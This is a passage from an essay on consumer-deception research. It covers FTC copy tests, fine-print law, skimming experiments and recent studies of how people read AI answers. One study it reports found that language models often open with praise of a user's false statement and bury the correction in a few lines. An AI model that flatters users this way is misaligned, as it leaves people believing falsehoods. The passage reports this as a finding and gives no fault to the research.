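Controlling exposure also helps researchers establish cause. In a case about Wonder Bread, researchers telephoned women in four cities, using those who remembered the advertisement as the test group and those who didn't as the control group. The FTC praised the survey, but women who already liked the bread may have been more likely to remember its advertising, in which case the two groups would have held different beliefs anyway. A researcher who decides at random who sees the advertisement avoids this problem. She also avoids a problem Preston raises, that people questioned a day later may be repeating something they learned in the meantime.

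Random assignment does not require forced reading, though. A researcher could randomly give people one of two versions of a page, let them read as much as they liked, and still attribute any difference in their beliefs to the version. This was difficult with television in the 1970s, because a broadcaster sent the same commercial to every home in a city. It is easy with AI answers, which a developer can vary from one user to the next. The need to establish cause is therefore a much weaker reason for artificial viewing with AI text than it was with Dry Ban.

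Some of the tribunals' tolerance had less to do with method than with the fact that companies regularly attacked tests they had used in their own business. Thompson Medical, which made a pain-relief cream called Aspercreme, criticised a copy test that it had earlier used to choose which commercial to broadcast. The FTC pointed this out and gave the test some weight.

### When tribunals discount a survey

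After Dry Ban, Preston found no FTC case in which anyone had successfully criticised a test merely because the viewing was artificial. The FTC did discount some surveys because of specific differences from ordinary viewing. In Thompson Medical (1984), researchers had shown people the Aspercreme commercial once in a theatre, along with one other commercial, and questioned them the next day. The FTC thought that these conditions had probably exaggerated the number who wrongly believed that the cream contained aspirin. Jacoby and Hoyer had expected artificial viewing to reduce confusion, but they were thinking of heightened attention, while the FTC was thinking of a single showing and a long delay.

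In a 1983 decision about painkillers made by Bristol-Myers, the FTC thought that participants in theatre tests tended to concentrate on a commercial's main idea, even though they had to sit through all of it. It thought this made the results less useful for other claims.

The FTC was stricter about testing the whole advertisement. In a case against Standard Oil of California, it rejected surveys that had asked people about individual slogans, because a slogan can mean something different in the full advertisement. The same rule would count against a panel that tested only the first sentence of the heater reply. But the rule concerns what researchers show participants, not how much of it they read, so a natural-reading test can satisfy it as well as a forced one.

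### Fine print and the hurried reader

American deception law has long assumed that people do not read carefully. In a 1942 case about medicines for menstrual pain, an appeals court held that the law protects buyers who "do not stop to analyze" and go by general impressions. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may glance only at the headline, and that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim.

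Six years after that 1942 decision, the US Supreme Court dealt with the difference between close and casual reading in *Donaldson v. Read Magazine*. Advertisements for a puzzle contest had promoted the puzzles in large, plain type and mentioned in small type, under the heading "Official Rules of the Contest", that tied entrants might have to write an essay to break the tie. A lower court had cleared the publisher because "a close analysis of this material discloses the complete plan". The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an advertisement can mislead as a whole even when every sentence in it is true, because of what it leaves out or how it is printed.

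A forced-exposure panel puts participants in roughly the position of the lower court. They look at the whole advertisement, perhaps twice, and then answer questions about it. If they notice the small type, the survey may find little deception in the kind of layout that the Supreme Court condemned. A low rate of deception is therefore weak evidence that an advertisement with an important qualifier in small type is harmless. A high rate is much stronger evidence that the advertisement is deceptive, at least if most ordinary readers see the main claim.

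The Aspercreme results are of the second kind. Some of the commercials contained statements, required by the television networks, that contradicted the false impression. In the surveys, 17% to 38% of people still took away the message that the FTC had challenged. Viewers at home who missed the statements would presumably have been misled more often, although some of them would have missed the whole commercial.

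An older case comes closer to natural reading. Elliot Knitwear sold a sweater with a label that said "Cashmora" and, in smaller print below, "No cashmere". Researchers handed people the sweater and asked what they thought of it, without drawing attention to the label. Twelve per cent volunteered that it contained cashmere, and 22 per cent said so when asked what it was made of. Preston and Richards consider it a weakness that the researchers didn't point out the label. They argue that some people may not have noticed it, and that the figures would probably have been higher if they had.

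That is true of people who missed the label altogether. But anyone told to read it would have been more likely to see "No cashmere", which would have lowered the figures. Whether forced reading would have raised or lowered the total depends on how many people had read only the first line, and the researchers had no record of that. For a shop that wants to know how many customers will buy the sweater by mistake, it was arguably better to hand people the sweater without mentioning the label.

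### How many misled people are enough

The FTC's 1983 statement treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", but gives no percentage. Preston and Richards collected the figures from earlier decisions. The table shows some of these figures and adds the Stouffer result from Andrews and Maronick.

| Case | Message in dispute | Share who took it away | How the FTC treated the share |
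|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal, 1952 | A pain remedy cures arthritis and rheumatism | 9% | Enough |
| Benrus Watch, 1964 | A ticketed price is the usual retail price | 14% | Enough |
| Firestone, 1972 | A tyre is safe under all conditions | 15% | Enough |
| Sun Oil, 1974 | Blended petrol keeps the benefits of the top grade | 62–65% | Enough |
| Bristol-Myers, 1975 | Dry Ban is dry | 14–33% | Substantial, but it dismissed the case |
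| Bristol-Myers, 1975 | Dry Ban leaves no visible residue | 2–4% | Too few |
| American Home Products, 1981 | Anacin relieves tension | 17–25% | Enough |
| Thompson Medical, 1984 | Aspercreme contains aspirin | 17–38% | Enough |
| Stouffer, 1994 | Lean Cuisine is low in sodium | 43–60% | Enough |

FTC commissioners Michael Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey summarised the traditional approach in 1984. They wrote that 20% or 25% might generally count as a substantial number, but a smaller share could be enough if the deception might cause physical injury or a large financial loss. They also stressed that the FTC had never fixed a minimum.

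These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The Benrus survey asked what people thought about watch prices in general. The Dry Ban range came from a case that included both natural and artificial viewing. Even a natural-viewing test like Burke's leaves out everyone who had forgotten the commercial by the next day. If 30% of viewers remember it and a fifth of those report a false claim, the result is 20%, but only 6% of all viewers have demonstrably taken the claim away. (Some of the others may hold the false belief without remembering where they got it.)

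The wording of the question can affect the results as much as how people view the advertisement. In one Aspercreme test, 3% of people mentioned aspirin in answer to an open question, while 22% said yes when asked directly whether the product contained it. For two similar creams in the same test, 5% and 6% said yes. Subtracting those answers as background noise leaves about 16%, so whether the commercial falls above or below a 20% line depends on the question and the correction.

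A 20% threshold taken from forced-exposure surveys therefore does not carry over to natural reading. With the two invented heater replies, a regulator who applied the threshold to forced results would act only against the reply with the remark about extension leads, while one who applied it to natural results would act only against the reply with the late qualifier. No single conversion factor could fix this, because forced exposure overstates the result for the first reply and understates it for the second.

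The older percentages can still be used as they were in cases such as Stouffer's. If a fifth of the people who have read a sentence draw a false conclusion from it, after a control group's answers are subtracted, that is good evidence that the sentence conveys the conclusion. A claim about how many people an advertisement or an AI answer misleads in ordinary use needs a figure from natural reading and a threshold chosen for that figure.

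Such a threshold might well be lower than 20%. Small percentages in a survey are ignored partly because guessing and yea-saying produce some false positives, but a good control group removes many of those. Audience size also matters more when the figure describes actual readers, since a remark that misleads 12% of a million users misleads 120,000 people. With both heater replies, a mistake could cause a fire, and Pertschuk and Bailey would have accepted a smaller share for that kind of physical injury.

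Survey percentages have decided only a small part of deception law. Preston and Richards cite a study of 3,337 FTC cases between 1916 and 1973, 87% of which contained no tangible evidence except the advertisements. In those cases the commissioners read the advertisements, probably more closely than most of the public did, and judged from them what the public would understand.

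## Experiments that change how closely people read

Advertising surveys rarely compared people who read an advertisement closely with people who skimmed the same one. Psychologists can make this comparison by telling people how to read or by changing the page so that people read it differently.

### Skimming and ordinary reading

In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) asked 60 native Swedish speakers at Lund University to read 146-word texts, close in length to the heater reply, under four instructions: read to understand, read very thoroughly, skim but still try to understand, or look for spelling mistakes, though the texts contained none. Participants read each text for as long as they liked, then answered five multiple-choice questions about it.

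Out of five questions, thorough readers scored 0.35 of a question (7 percentage points) higher than ordinary readers, and skimmers scored 0.69 (14 points) lower. Thorough readers spent about 30% more time on a text than ordinary readers, and skimmers spent roughly 40% less.

Panel researchers tell their participants something close to "read very thoroughly." If these results carried over to the heater reply, a panel would overstate accuracy by about 7 points for owners who read normally and by about 21 points for owners who skim. The real gap could be larger, because even the skimmers in Lund knew they would be asked questions.

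The spell-checkers also took almost 30% longer than ordinary readers and skipped fewer words, but they scored about as badly as the skimmers. A panel can therefore get people to look at every line without getting them to understand it, because understanding also depends on what they are trying to do as they read.

The Lund skimmers spread their time fairly evenly down the page, whereas ordinary readers spent less time on later words. This analysis leaves out the first and last lines, which people read very differently from the rest. Duggan and Payne's skimmers favoured the beginnings of paragraphs and pages. The most likely explanation for the difference is length. Duggan and Payne's skimmers had five minutes for 3,000 words and had to leave things out, while the Lund skimmers had only 146 words and no time limit, so they could look over every word. People who are told to skim the heater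 reply would therefore probably glance at the date restriction, which makes them poor stand-ins for an owner who stops at "yes".

Other researchers have also found that people who read faster understand less. In their 2016 review, *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Keith Rayner and four colleagues reported that educated adults usually read 200 to 400 words a minute, and that skimmers can go two to four times as fast, but with only moderate comprehension. They thought it unlikely that anyone could double or triple their speed and still understand a text as well. In an early eye-tracking experiment by Just and Carpenter, described in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, skimmers were about two and a half times as fast as normal readers. They looked directly at fewer words, and for about a tenth of a second less each time.

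### Main points and details

Qualifiers are usually details, so for a text that contains one, how well readers retain details matters most, and an average score can hide this. If skimmers retained the details but lost the main points, forced reading would do little to hide missed qualifiers.

Most early experiments found that skimmers lose main points and details at about the same rate. Duggan and Payne review several of them. In 1982, Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds, and their memory for important and unimportant statements fell by similar amounts as they read faster. Carver found the same with 100-word passages in 1984. So did Dyson and Haselgrove in 2000, with participants who read texts of about 500 words at roughly twice their normal speed. These participants remembered details less well than general information at both speeds, so they still knew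 least about the details when they skimmed.

Duggan and Payne doubted that skimmers choose so badly. They argued that short texts give a skimmer few clues about what to skip, and that equal drops in score need not mean equal drops in memory when the scores start at different levels. They therefore used long articles and asked whether a reader who is short of time does better to skim the whole article or to read half of it properly.

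In each of Duggan and Payne's experiments, 32 students skimmed one article and spent about the same time reading half of another at normal speed. The test on each article covered the whole text. Students judged whether 54 statements were true or false, and these covered main ideas, details and inferences from the text. Duggan and Payne scored the answers with d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well people tell true statements from false ones. A score of 0 means they can't tell them apart at all. Someone who favours neither "true" nor "false" gets about 69% of answers right with a score of 1 and about 84% with a score of 2.

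| What the comparison group read | Main ideas: skimmers | Main ideas: comparison | Details: skimmers | Details: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Half of a website with few links between pages | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
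| Half of a website with more links between pages | 1.44 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows, both for main ideas, were statistically reliable. Skimming never reliably helped with details, and it lost its advantage for main ideas when students could move only up and down a hierarchy of pages. In the second experiment, students who read half of every paragraph did about as well as the skimmers, so much of the benefit of skimming may come from sampling the whole text, regardless of which parts people read.

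The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much skimmers lose against people who read everything, which these comparisons do not show. Students who had read half the article judged 69% of the statements about main ideas correctly, and about 65% of those about details. If they were guessing about the half they never saw, they must have got about 88% and 79% right on the half they read. Skimmers got about 78% and 65%, so skimming would have cost them around 10 points on main ideas and 14 on details. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that students were guessing. If they could work out 60% of the answers for the unseen half from general knowledge, the loss on main ideas would disappear and the loss on details would shrink to about 4 points.

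The closest measure of misreading in these results is how often students accepted false statements as true. In the first experiment, skimmers accepted 28% of false statements about main ideas, almost the same as the half-text readers, but 40% of those about details, compared with 32% for the half-text readers. Some of this difference arose because skimmers were more likely to answer "true" to any statement. Some of the errors were also guesses, since students had no "don't know" option.

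"Important" also has a narrow meaning here, because twenty other students had rated each sentence for its importance to the general meaning of the article. By that standard, the date in the heater reply is probably a detail, since the reply is mainly about whether the heater is safe at night. But the date is the most important thing in the reply for the owner of a 2021 heater, who could miss it by skimming well for the gist.

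It is also uncertain how well skimmers can pick out even generally important information. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, a later analysis of Duggan and Payne's eye-tracking data found that skimmers directed their attention to the most important information and remembered more as a result. *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* reports an experiment with web pages in which people generally spent longer on sentences that raters considered important, but the difference was smaller when they skimmed. Skimmers may be able to select important information, but less precisely than people who read for comprehension. For a 120-word reply, the early experiments with short texts are probably the better guide, and they give little reason to think that skimmers will find the qualifier.

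### Notices shown by default and notices behind a link

Privacy policies and terms of service allow a more natural comparison, because researchers can change how people read them without telling anyone to skim. A website can display the whole text before the "agree" button, or put it behind a link and let people agree without opening it.

In a 2016 eye-tracking study by Nili Steinfeld, people who saw a privacy policy by default tended to read it with some care, whereas most of those who could agree without opening it skipped it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review for the UK government, likewise found that people reported engaging more with terms when a site showed the full text by default. Self-reports are weak evidence, given how many readers of the allergy drug advertisement overstated what they had read. The review also found that more people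 clicked on the terms when told they would take only five minutes to read, a gentler method that left people free to choose.

According to a Behavioural Insights Team technical report on online contracts, estimates of the share of people who open terms or privacy policies range from under 1% to roughly 20%.

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested what people would agree to without reading. Roos's *The Real Reason Website and App Terms of Service Are So Confusing* describes how 543 students believed they were trying out a new social network called NameDrop, which the researchers had invented, and 74% of them did not read its privacy policy. A clause in the terms of service, which Sovern quotes on a consumer law blog, assigned each user's first-born child to the company. If a user had no children yet, the clause remained enforceable until 2050. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016)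 reports that hundreds of students agreed to this, and to the site passing their data to the US National Security Agency.

Clicking "agree" doesn't show what anyone believed, though the result is often presented as evidence of how little people understand. Some students may have read the clause and assumed it was a joke or that no court would enforce it. Those who never saw it formed no belief about it from the text, so they are cases of no uptake. They may have supposed the terms were ordinary, but that belief would have come from their experience of other websites.

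If a panel had made the same students read the terms line by line, most would presumably have noticed the clause about their children. The panel would therefore have greatly overstated how well NameDrop's users understood the terms. It would have understated misreading little, if at all, because few of the people who skipped the terms had misread them.

This changes if the page that everyone sees makes a claim and the hidden text corrects it. Suppose a sign-up page promises that the site keeps messages private, and the terms behind a link list the exceptions. Using the invented rates from the heater example, 12% of people who read both passages misread the promise, compared with 60% of those who read only the promise. If 20% of users read the terms, about 50% of all users misread the promise. If 1% read them, almost 60% do. A panel that displayed both texts in full would report 12%. An AI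 developer who moves caveats behind a "show more" button creates the same gap between the panel's result and the rate among actual users.

*Designing for understanding*, a 2026 eye-tracking experiment, compared three layouts for a privacy policy: continuous scrolling text, sections that open when clicked, and the same sections with short previews. The layouts changed where people looked and how they moved through the policy, but they did not uniformly improve comprehension. People who kept their attention on the text understood it better, but this doesn't prove that attention was the cause, since people who already knew something about privacy may have found the policy easier to pay attention to.

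Experiments on notices come closest to testing forced reading against chosen reading, but they usually measure only opening rates, reading times and clicks on "agree". These show how many people a notice reached. Measuring a misled rate also requires asking people about a specific false belief.

### Interfaces that change what people read or accept

A page can also guide readers without hiding any words. Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM), a display technique, uses a language model to find words that can be cut from a sentence while keeping it grammatical. It shows these words in progressively lighter grey, so that a skimmer can read only the dark ones. All of the text stays legible in case the model fades something important.

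*Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024) tested GP-TSM, which fades some words in a text, on 24 college students. Each student read passages from the Graduate Record Examinations, a US admissions test, at their own pace, some in plain text and some with fading. With fading, students spent on average over 100 milliseconds longer on each of the darkest words than on each of the lightest. They were also more likely to skip the light words than students who saw the same words in plain text.

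The effect on comprehension was much less clear. Students answered an average of 0.71 out of two questions correctly with fading and 0.62 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment had too few students and questions to establish a modest benefit or rule out a modest harm. The title describes the students as skimmers, but nobody had told them to skim.

The changes in eye movements are reason enough to be cautious about fading qualifiers. The heater reply limits its advice to "heaters made from March 2023 onwards". That sentence would still be grammatical if it ended at "heaters", so a system of this kind could fade the one phrase that an owner of an old heater needs. Students still sometimes looked at faded words such as "however" and "therefore", and at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs, so a qualifier that starts with "however" might have a better chance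 of being read than one buried mid-sentence. A forced panel would be a poor test of the display because it would make everyone read the grey words.

Other interfaces make people think before they act. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

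The researchers randomly assigned 196 students, in roughly equal numbers, to three versions of the task. Some accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Others also had to write a reason for each decision. The rest received the suggestions as a batch and could accept them all at once, as in many commercial writing tools. A configuration error prevented students in the batch group from selecting several suggestions without accepting them all, so the researchers used this group only as a descriptive baseline.

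The main comparison therefore covered the 129 students who decided item by item, with or without giving reasons. Those who gave no reasons adopted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those who had to give reasons adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones. Requiring reasons widened the gap between the two adoption rates from 16 points to 45, so students became more selective rather than just rejecting more suggestions.

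The experiment is indirect evidence about comprehension, because a student could understand that a suggestion recommended a certain theory and adopt it without knowing that the theory was invented. It is useful here because it shows how much a small demand changed what people did with AI text, even though they already had to decide on every item. Panel researchers often make similar demands, such as asking participants to explain an answer in their own words. If those demands make participants think harder than users do, a panel will underestimate how readily users act on a flawed answer.

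The reason the requirement worked is less certain. Many of the written reasons were superficial, and Tao and colleagues say their design isolates the effect of the requirement but does not identify the mechanism. Some students may have evaluated the suggestions more carefully, while others may have hesitated to accept something they would have to defend in writing. Students who gave reasons still adopted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

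### Mistakes that remain after close reading

Making people read all of a text does not prevent misreadings that come from what they add to it. Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987) studied such misreadings in *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language*, with 103 students at Kansas State University. The students read a story containing 16 advertising slogans, in which someone drives past billboards and listens to the radio. Half of the slogans made a claim directly, such as "Eradicold cures the flu", and the other half only implied it, as in "Eradicold fights the flu". Each slogan was direct for some students and implied for others.

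The students read at their own speed, did a short unrelated task and then took several memory tests. One was multiple choice, with four options for each slogan: the direct claim, the implied version, and direct and implied versions of a different claim. Students chose an option that stated a claim outright for 45% of the slogans that had only implied one.

After reading a direct claim, students chose an implied version 33% of the time, although Harris and colleagues write that this opposite mistake seldom happened. Much of the confusion was therefore ordinary forgetting or guessing, and the tendency to strengthen a claim accounts for the difference between the two error rates, about 11 points. When another 35 students took the multiple-choice test without the earlier memory tests, the difference was about 14 points, so the delay doesn't explain it.

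A fill-in-the-blanks test gave similar results. Students supplied a direct claim for an average of 1.9 of the eight slogans that had only implied one, and for 2.2 of the eight that had stated it. In earlier experiments with real and imaginary brands, and with written and spoken advertisements, Harris had also found that people remember strong implications as assertions.

These mistakes would still occur under forced exposure, since the students made them about slogans that the experimenters had asked them to read. An AI answer that says a setting "helps prevent overheating" could leave careful readers believing that it prevents overheating. A panel can detect this kind of problem well, but it might overstate the problem. In Johar's study, it was the involved readers who completed an advertiser's unfinished comparisons, so skimmers might make fewer such inferences. Harris and colleagues had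 no group of skimmers with which to test this.

Harris and colleagues also tried to vary why people were reading by telling some students to imagine that they were going shopping and others that they were visiting a friend. The instructions made no measurable difference to what the students remembered. The purpose of a trip may not matter much for this kind of memory, but it seems at least as likely that imagining a purpose is a weak substitute for having one. Asking panel participants to "imagine that you own this heater" may therefore not give them an owner's motives.

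Readers can also miss a false presupposition, an untrue assumption built into a sentence. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. They understand the question well enough to answer it but do not check each part against what they know.

Skimming may make such checks less likely. *Reading and skimming clinical information* (Soltan, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tracked the eye movements of fourth-year medical students. In one, 28 students averaged 202 words a minute when reading short case descriptions for comprehension and 471 when skimming them for the gist. In another, 20 students read 56 statements, some of them medically wrong, such as one that listed bruising around the eyes among the effects of type 2 diabetes. When the students read carefully, they spent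 about 2.1 seconds rereading each inaccurate statement and 1.7 seconds rereading each accurate one. When they skimmed, the times were 0.53 and 0.45 seconds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Soltan and colleagues conclude that skimmers relate a text to their knowledge more superficially, but the evidence is suggestive and limited. Careful readers spent 24% longer rereading the inaccurate statements and skimmers 16% longer, a smaller contrast than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. With only 20 students, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. The researchers did not ask the students whether the statements were true, so a student may have noticed an error and moved on without rereading it.

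In Preston and Richards's terms, a reader who misses a falsehood may be deceived without having misunderstood anything. If the heater reply wrongly presupposed that every unit has a tip-over sensor, an owner who believed it would still correctly answer a question beginning "According to the answer". A researcher who wanted to find out whether she noticed the error would have to ask what she now believes about the heater itself, and know what she believed before reading the reply.

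### Why assigned skimming differs from skimming by choice

According to *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, people skim either to find specific information or to get a general idea of a text. In most experiments, the researcher decides which one participants do. *Beyond Instructed Tasks* (2025), a study of students' reading in classrooms, points out that many definitions of skimming come from research that fixed the purpose of reading in advance. It adds that people make similar eye movements when looking for a detail and when skimming for the gist, so researchers may not be able to tell a reader's purpose from a recording of their gaze.

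People told to skim still have to cover the whole text, as they did in both Lund and Manchester, so they tend to read all of it lightly. The heater owner may instead read the first sentence carefully and skip the rest.

People who skim by choice may also differ from people who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of owners already know that old heaters can be risky. Of these owners, 10% misread the reply if they skim it and 2% if they read it closely. Of the other half, 60% misread it if they skim and 12% if they read closely. An experiment that randomly assigned owners to skim or read closely would find that 35% of the skimmers and 7% of the close readers misread the reply.

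If 60% of owners skim at home, combining the two results gives a misled rate of about 24%. But that is correct only if knowledgeable owners are as likely to skim as everyone else. If 80% of knowledgeable owners skim, because they feel they know the subject, and only 40% of the others do, the true rate is about 20%. If the proportions are reversed, because people who know about the risk read more carefully, it is about 28%. The experiment would give the same results in all three cases.

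Assigned skimming is still the best way to establish what fast reading does to comprehension, because the same people can read comparable texts both ways. For the earlier model, it can estimate how much more often people misread passages they have looked at only briefly, but not the shares of people who read both the claim and the qualifier, only the claim, or neither. To estimate those shares, a researcher has to give people a reason to open the text, let them stop when they like, and record how far they got.

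## What people take from AI text when they read it for another task

An incidental task gives people that kind of reason to open a text. In an invented study, a researcher gives participants the heater reply and asks them to work out what it costs to run the Norvik 200 for one night. Once they enter a figure, the reply disappears and she asks whether a heater from 2021 is safe to leave on. Nobody has told them how closely to read, so they decide how much of the reply they need.

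The task largely determines how people read. People looking for a cost will go to the sentence about kilowatt-hours and may barely notice the opening "yes". People deciding whether to put the heater in a guest's bedroom will probably read the "yes" first and may stop there. Only the second task resembles what the owner was doing. Another limitation is that comprehension questions can surprise each reader only once.

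Most people who use AI answers read them for another task. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on chatbots and similar systems that companies, hospitals and public bodies provide. Users of these systems are typically trying to find a product or get health advice. Research on conversation suggests that people seldom assess whether a claim is true unless something prompts them to.

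Studies of people using AI for a task usually record what people did with an answer and seldom what they thought it said. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examined whether people relied on the AI, six whether they checked it, and two whether they became sceptical. In one of the 18, Bean and colleagues had 1,298 members of the public work through medical scenarios. Those given a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models alone did so in 94.9%. Users may have misread the answers or left symptoms out of their questions, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

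### Corrections in a list of search terms

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests whether people who use an AI reply to find search terms also take in its correction of a false statement. The researchers first collected replies from seven language models in five languages. In one type of request, a student preparing for an exam mentions a false statement and asks for related search terms or study resources. The researchers made these statements by completing exam questions with wrong answers.

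The models often corrected such users but seldom made the correction prominent. Across all requests for information, including some from imaginary professors, 65.3% of replies contained pushback, meaning words that present the user's statement as wrong or doubtful. In 29.4% of replies, and 60.1% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pushback was mixed with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. Replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. Many replies therefore have the same structure as the heater reply. A student who reads that her statement is "excellent and insightful" and then jumps to the search terms has read the claim without its qualifier.

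The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific, 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Participants saw the student's statement and rated its accuracy on a five-point scale. The next page showed a model's reply, and they had to pick the three best search terms from it as if they were the student. On the page after that, they rated how clear and helpful the reply was, then rated the statement's accuracy again. Each participant did this for five replies.

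Each participant saw one of four kinds of reply, chosen at random. The replies refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back only indirectly (for example, by calling it an oversimplification), affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or only affirmed it.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the accuracy ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of final ratings, and German speakers in 43.8%. After indirect pushback, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. Chinese speakers changed their minds reliably only after affirmation followed by indirect pushback, which surprised the researchers. That result may be partly due to chance, since each language had roughly 25 people per condition and used different statements.

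The final question in the experiment was how accurate the statement seemed "to you now", so it measured participants' own beliefs rather than whether they noticed the correction or what they thought the reply said. The 46.7% therefore includes people who already thought the statement was false, and it leaves out anyone who read the refutation but didn't believe it. Some of the remaining 53.3% may have chosen the middle of the scale, which is closer to taking nothing from the reply than to misreading it.

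Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the English speakers would have called the statement inaccurate without any reply. If everyone else read the refutation and a third of them believed it, the final figure would be about 47%. The figure would be about the same if only 42% of them read the refutation and 80% of those readers believed it. Making everyone read the refutation would raise the figure to 84% in the second case but leave it unchanged in the first. An extra group, shown the same replies and told to look for a correction, could have shown which case was closer to the truth. The study had no such group, so it does not isolate the effect of exposure.

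The study also does not test the effect of placement. It used replies in which the relevant wording appeared in the first fifth, so that its position would not affect the comparison. Many people remained uncorrected even though the correction began near the top, and a correction near the end might well correct fewer people.

The replies differed in the amount of pushback as well as its wording. Those with explicit refutation contained several refuting phrases, while those with only indirect pushback had at most two lines of it. Explicit refutation may have worked better because it was clearer, or because people skimming for the search terms had more chances to see it. Indirect wording can also fail with careful readers, who may reasonably conclude that a claim called an "oversimplification" is roughly right.

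The task was also only partly incidental. Participants had to judge the statement's accuracy before they saw the first reply, which showed them what the researchers cared about, and they had made ten such judgements by the end. The researchers removed people who finished exceptionally fast or typed nonsense as search terms. They add that real students might behave differently, because Prolific workers have an incentive to pay attention and many have experience of evaluating AI. Students might look at less of the reply if they only want search terms, or more if they are worried about the exam.

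### What people recognise in their own drafts

In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave participants a stronger reason to read AI text by asking them to produce something from it. The 62 participants were aged 18 to 30 and were mostly experienced users of language models in China. Each worked with a chatbot to write a club trip announcement, a post looking for a roommate or a lecture announcement, with the chat beside an editable draft. After about 22 minutes on average, they submitted the draft and answered up to 20 four-option questions about it. They answered 881 of 1,187 questions correctly (74.22%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

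Because every draft was different, the researchers could not write the questions in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke each final draft into single pieces of information, such as the check-in time, and removed duplicates. For each piece it wrote a question, the correct answer and three wrong ones. The wrong answers had to be plausible, of the same type as the correct one and similar in length, and nothing in the draft could support them. If a post listed both a gym and a laundry room, for example, "a laundry room" could not be a wrong answer to a question about which amenity the post mentioned. The model then checked its questions, tried once to repair any faulty ones and discarded those that still failed. No person independently checked the questions.

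If participants guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew the answer to about 66% of the questions. By that estimate, they had not taken in about a third of the information the questions covered, even though they were supposedly about to publish it. The correction for guessing is only rough, because when participants gave the lowest confidence rating, they were right 10.2% of the time, well below chance.

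Confidence ratings also help to separate misreading a point from not taking it in. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 102 of their 306 wrong answers. These confident errors, about 9% of all answers, are the closest thing in the study to misreadings. The other 204 look more like guesses by participants who hadn't taken the point in, since there was no "don't know" option. Some of the confident errors may have had other causes, such as a faulty question or a memory of an earlier version, since each draft went through about 34 versions on average.

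Even a correct answer shows only recognition, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge. Recognition is weaker than comprehension because the right answer is on the screen, and a person can pick it out without knowing what follows from it. The owner of a 2021 heater might correctly choose "March 2023" as the date in the reply and still not realise that the advice doesn't apply to her heater. Testing one piece of information at a time makes this worse, since people can recognise a claim and its qualifier separately without connecting them.

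Participants could also have known some answers without reading the draft. For example, the instructions for the lecture announcement gave the starting time. The model's checks were meant to exclude questions that people could answer from common knowledge, but *TraceMind* does not describe a check against the instructions.

Recognition was higher when people had done more with the text. For information that came from the chatbot, participants answered 67.7% of questions correctly if they had never edited that part of the draft, 76.3% if they had edited it once and 79.4% if they had revised it repeatedly. Time on screen was also related to recognition, but less clearly. For information visible for longer than the median, estimated recognition was 75.3% when people had done little with it and 81.8% when they had clicked on, revisited or revised it more. These are correlations, and people may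 have edited the parts that already interested them.

*TraceMind* had no group that was told to read a finished draft, so the 74% does not show how much forced reading would add. The setting was also not fully natural, because participants had to write at least 1,500 characters and record their screens. They read a guide to the procedure beforehand, so they may have known that questions were coming. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question and closes the window would probably take in less.

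### Asking people directly whether an AI answer is right

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, told participants to judge the AI's reasoning, so they were not reading it for another task. The researchers gave 24 people, mostly in professional jobs, 15 problems from an adapted test of critical thinking. Each problem came with a GPT-5 answer of 42 to 150 words, containing step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted an error in the conclusion. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct.

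When the AI was wrong, participants had an estimated 25% chance of saying so for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Random guessing would have given 50%, so participants mostly agreed with the AI's wrong answers when they were short or long. When the AI was right, participants agreed with it about 71% to 81% of the time.

The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is weak evidence that medium length is best. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. With seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one unusually easy problem could have raised the figure for medium answers. The researchers also sorted existing answers by length instead of writing each answer at three lengths, and they did not separate the effect of length from that of reading time.

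The low scores are more informative because they show that making people attend to a text does not ensure that they catch its mistakes. Everyone knew their job was to judge the answer, and the mistake was in the final line, where it contradicted the reasoning above. Some participants wrote that they had seen the contradiction, but many accepted the conclusion anyway.

Readers can miss an error in an answer they understood, so a comprehension panel might have found that almost everyone understood the same answers. The scores therefore can't be compared with those from *Pushback in a Haystack* or *TraceMind* to show the effect of forced reading.

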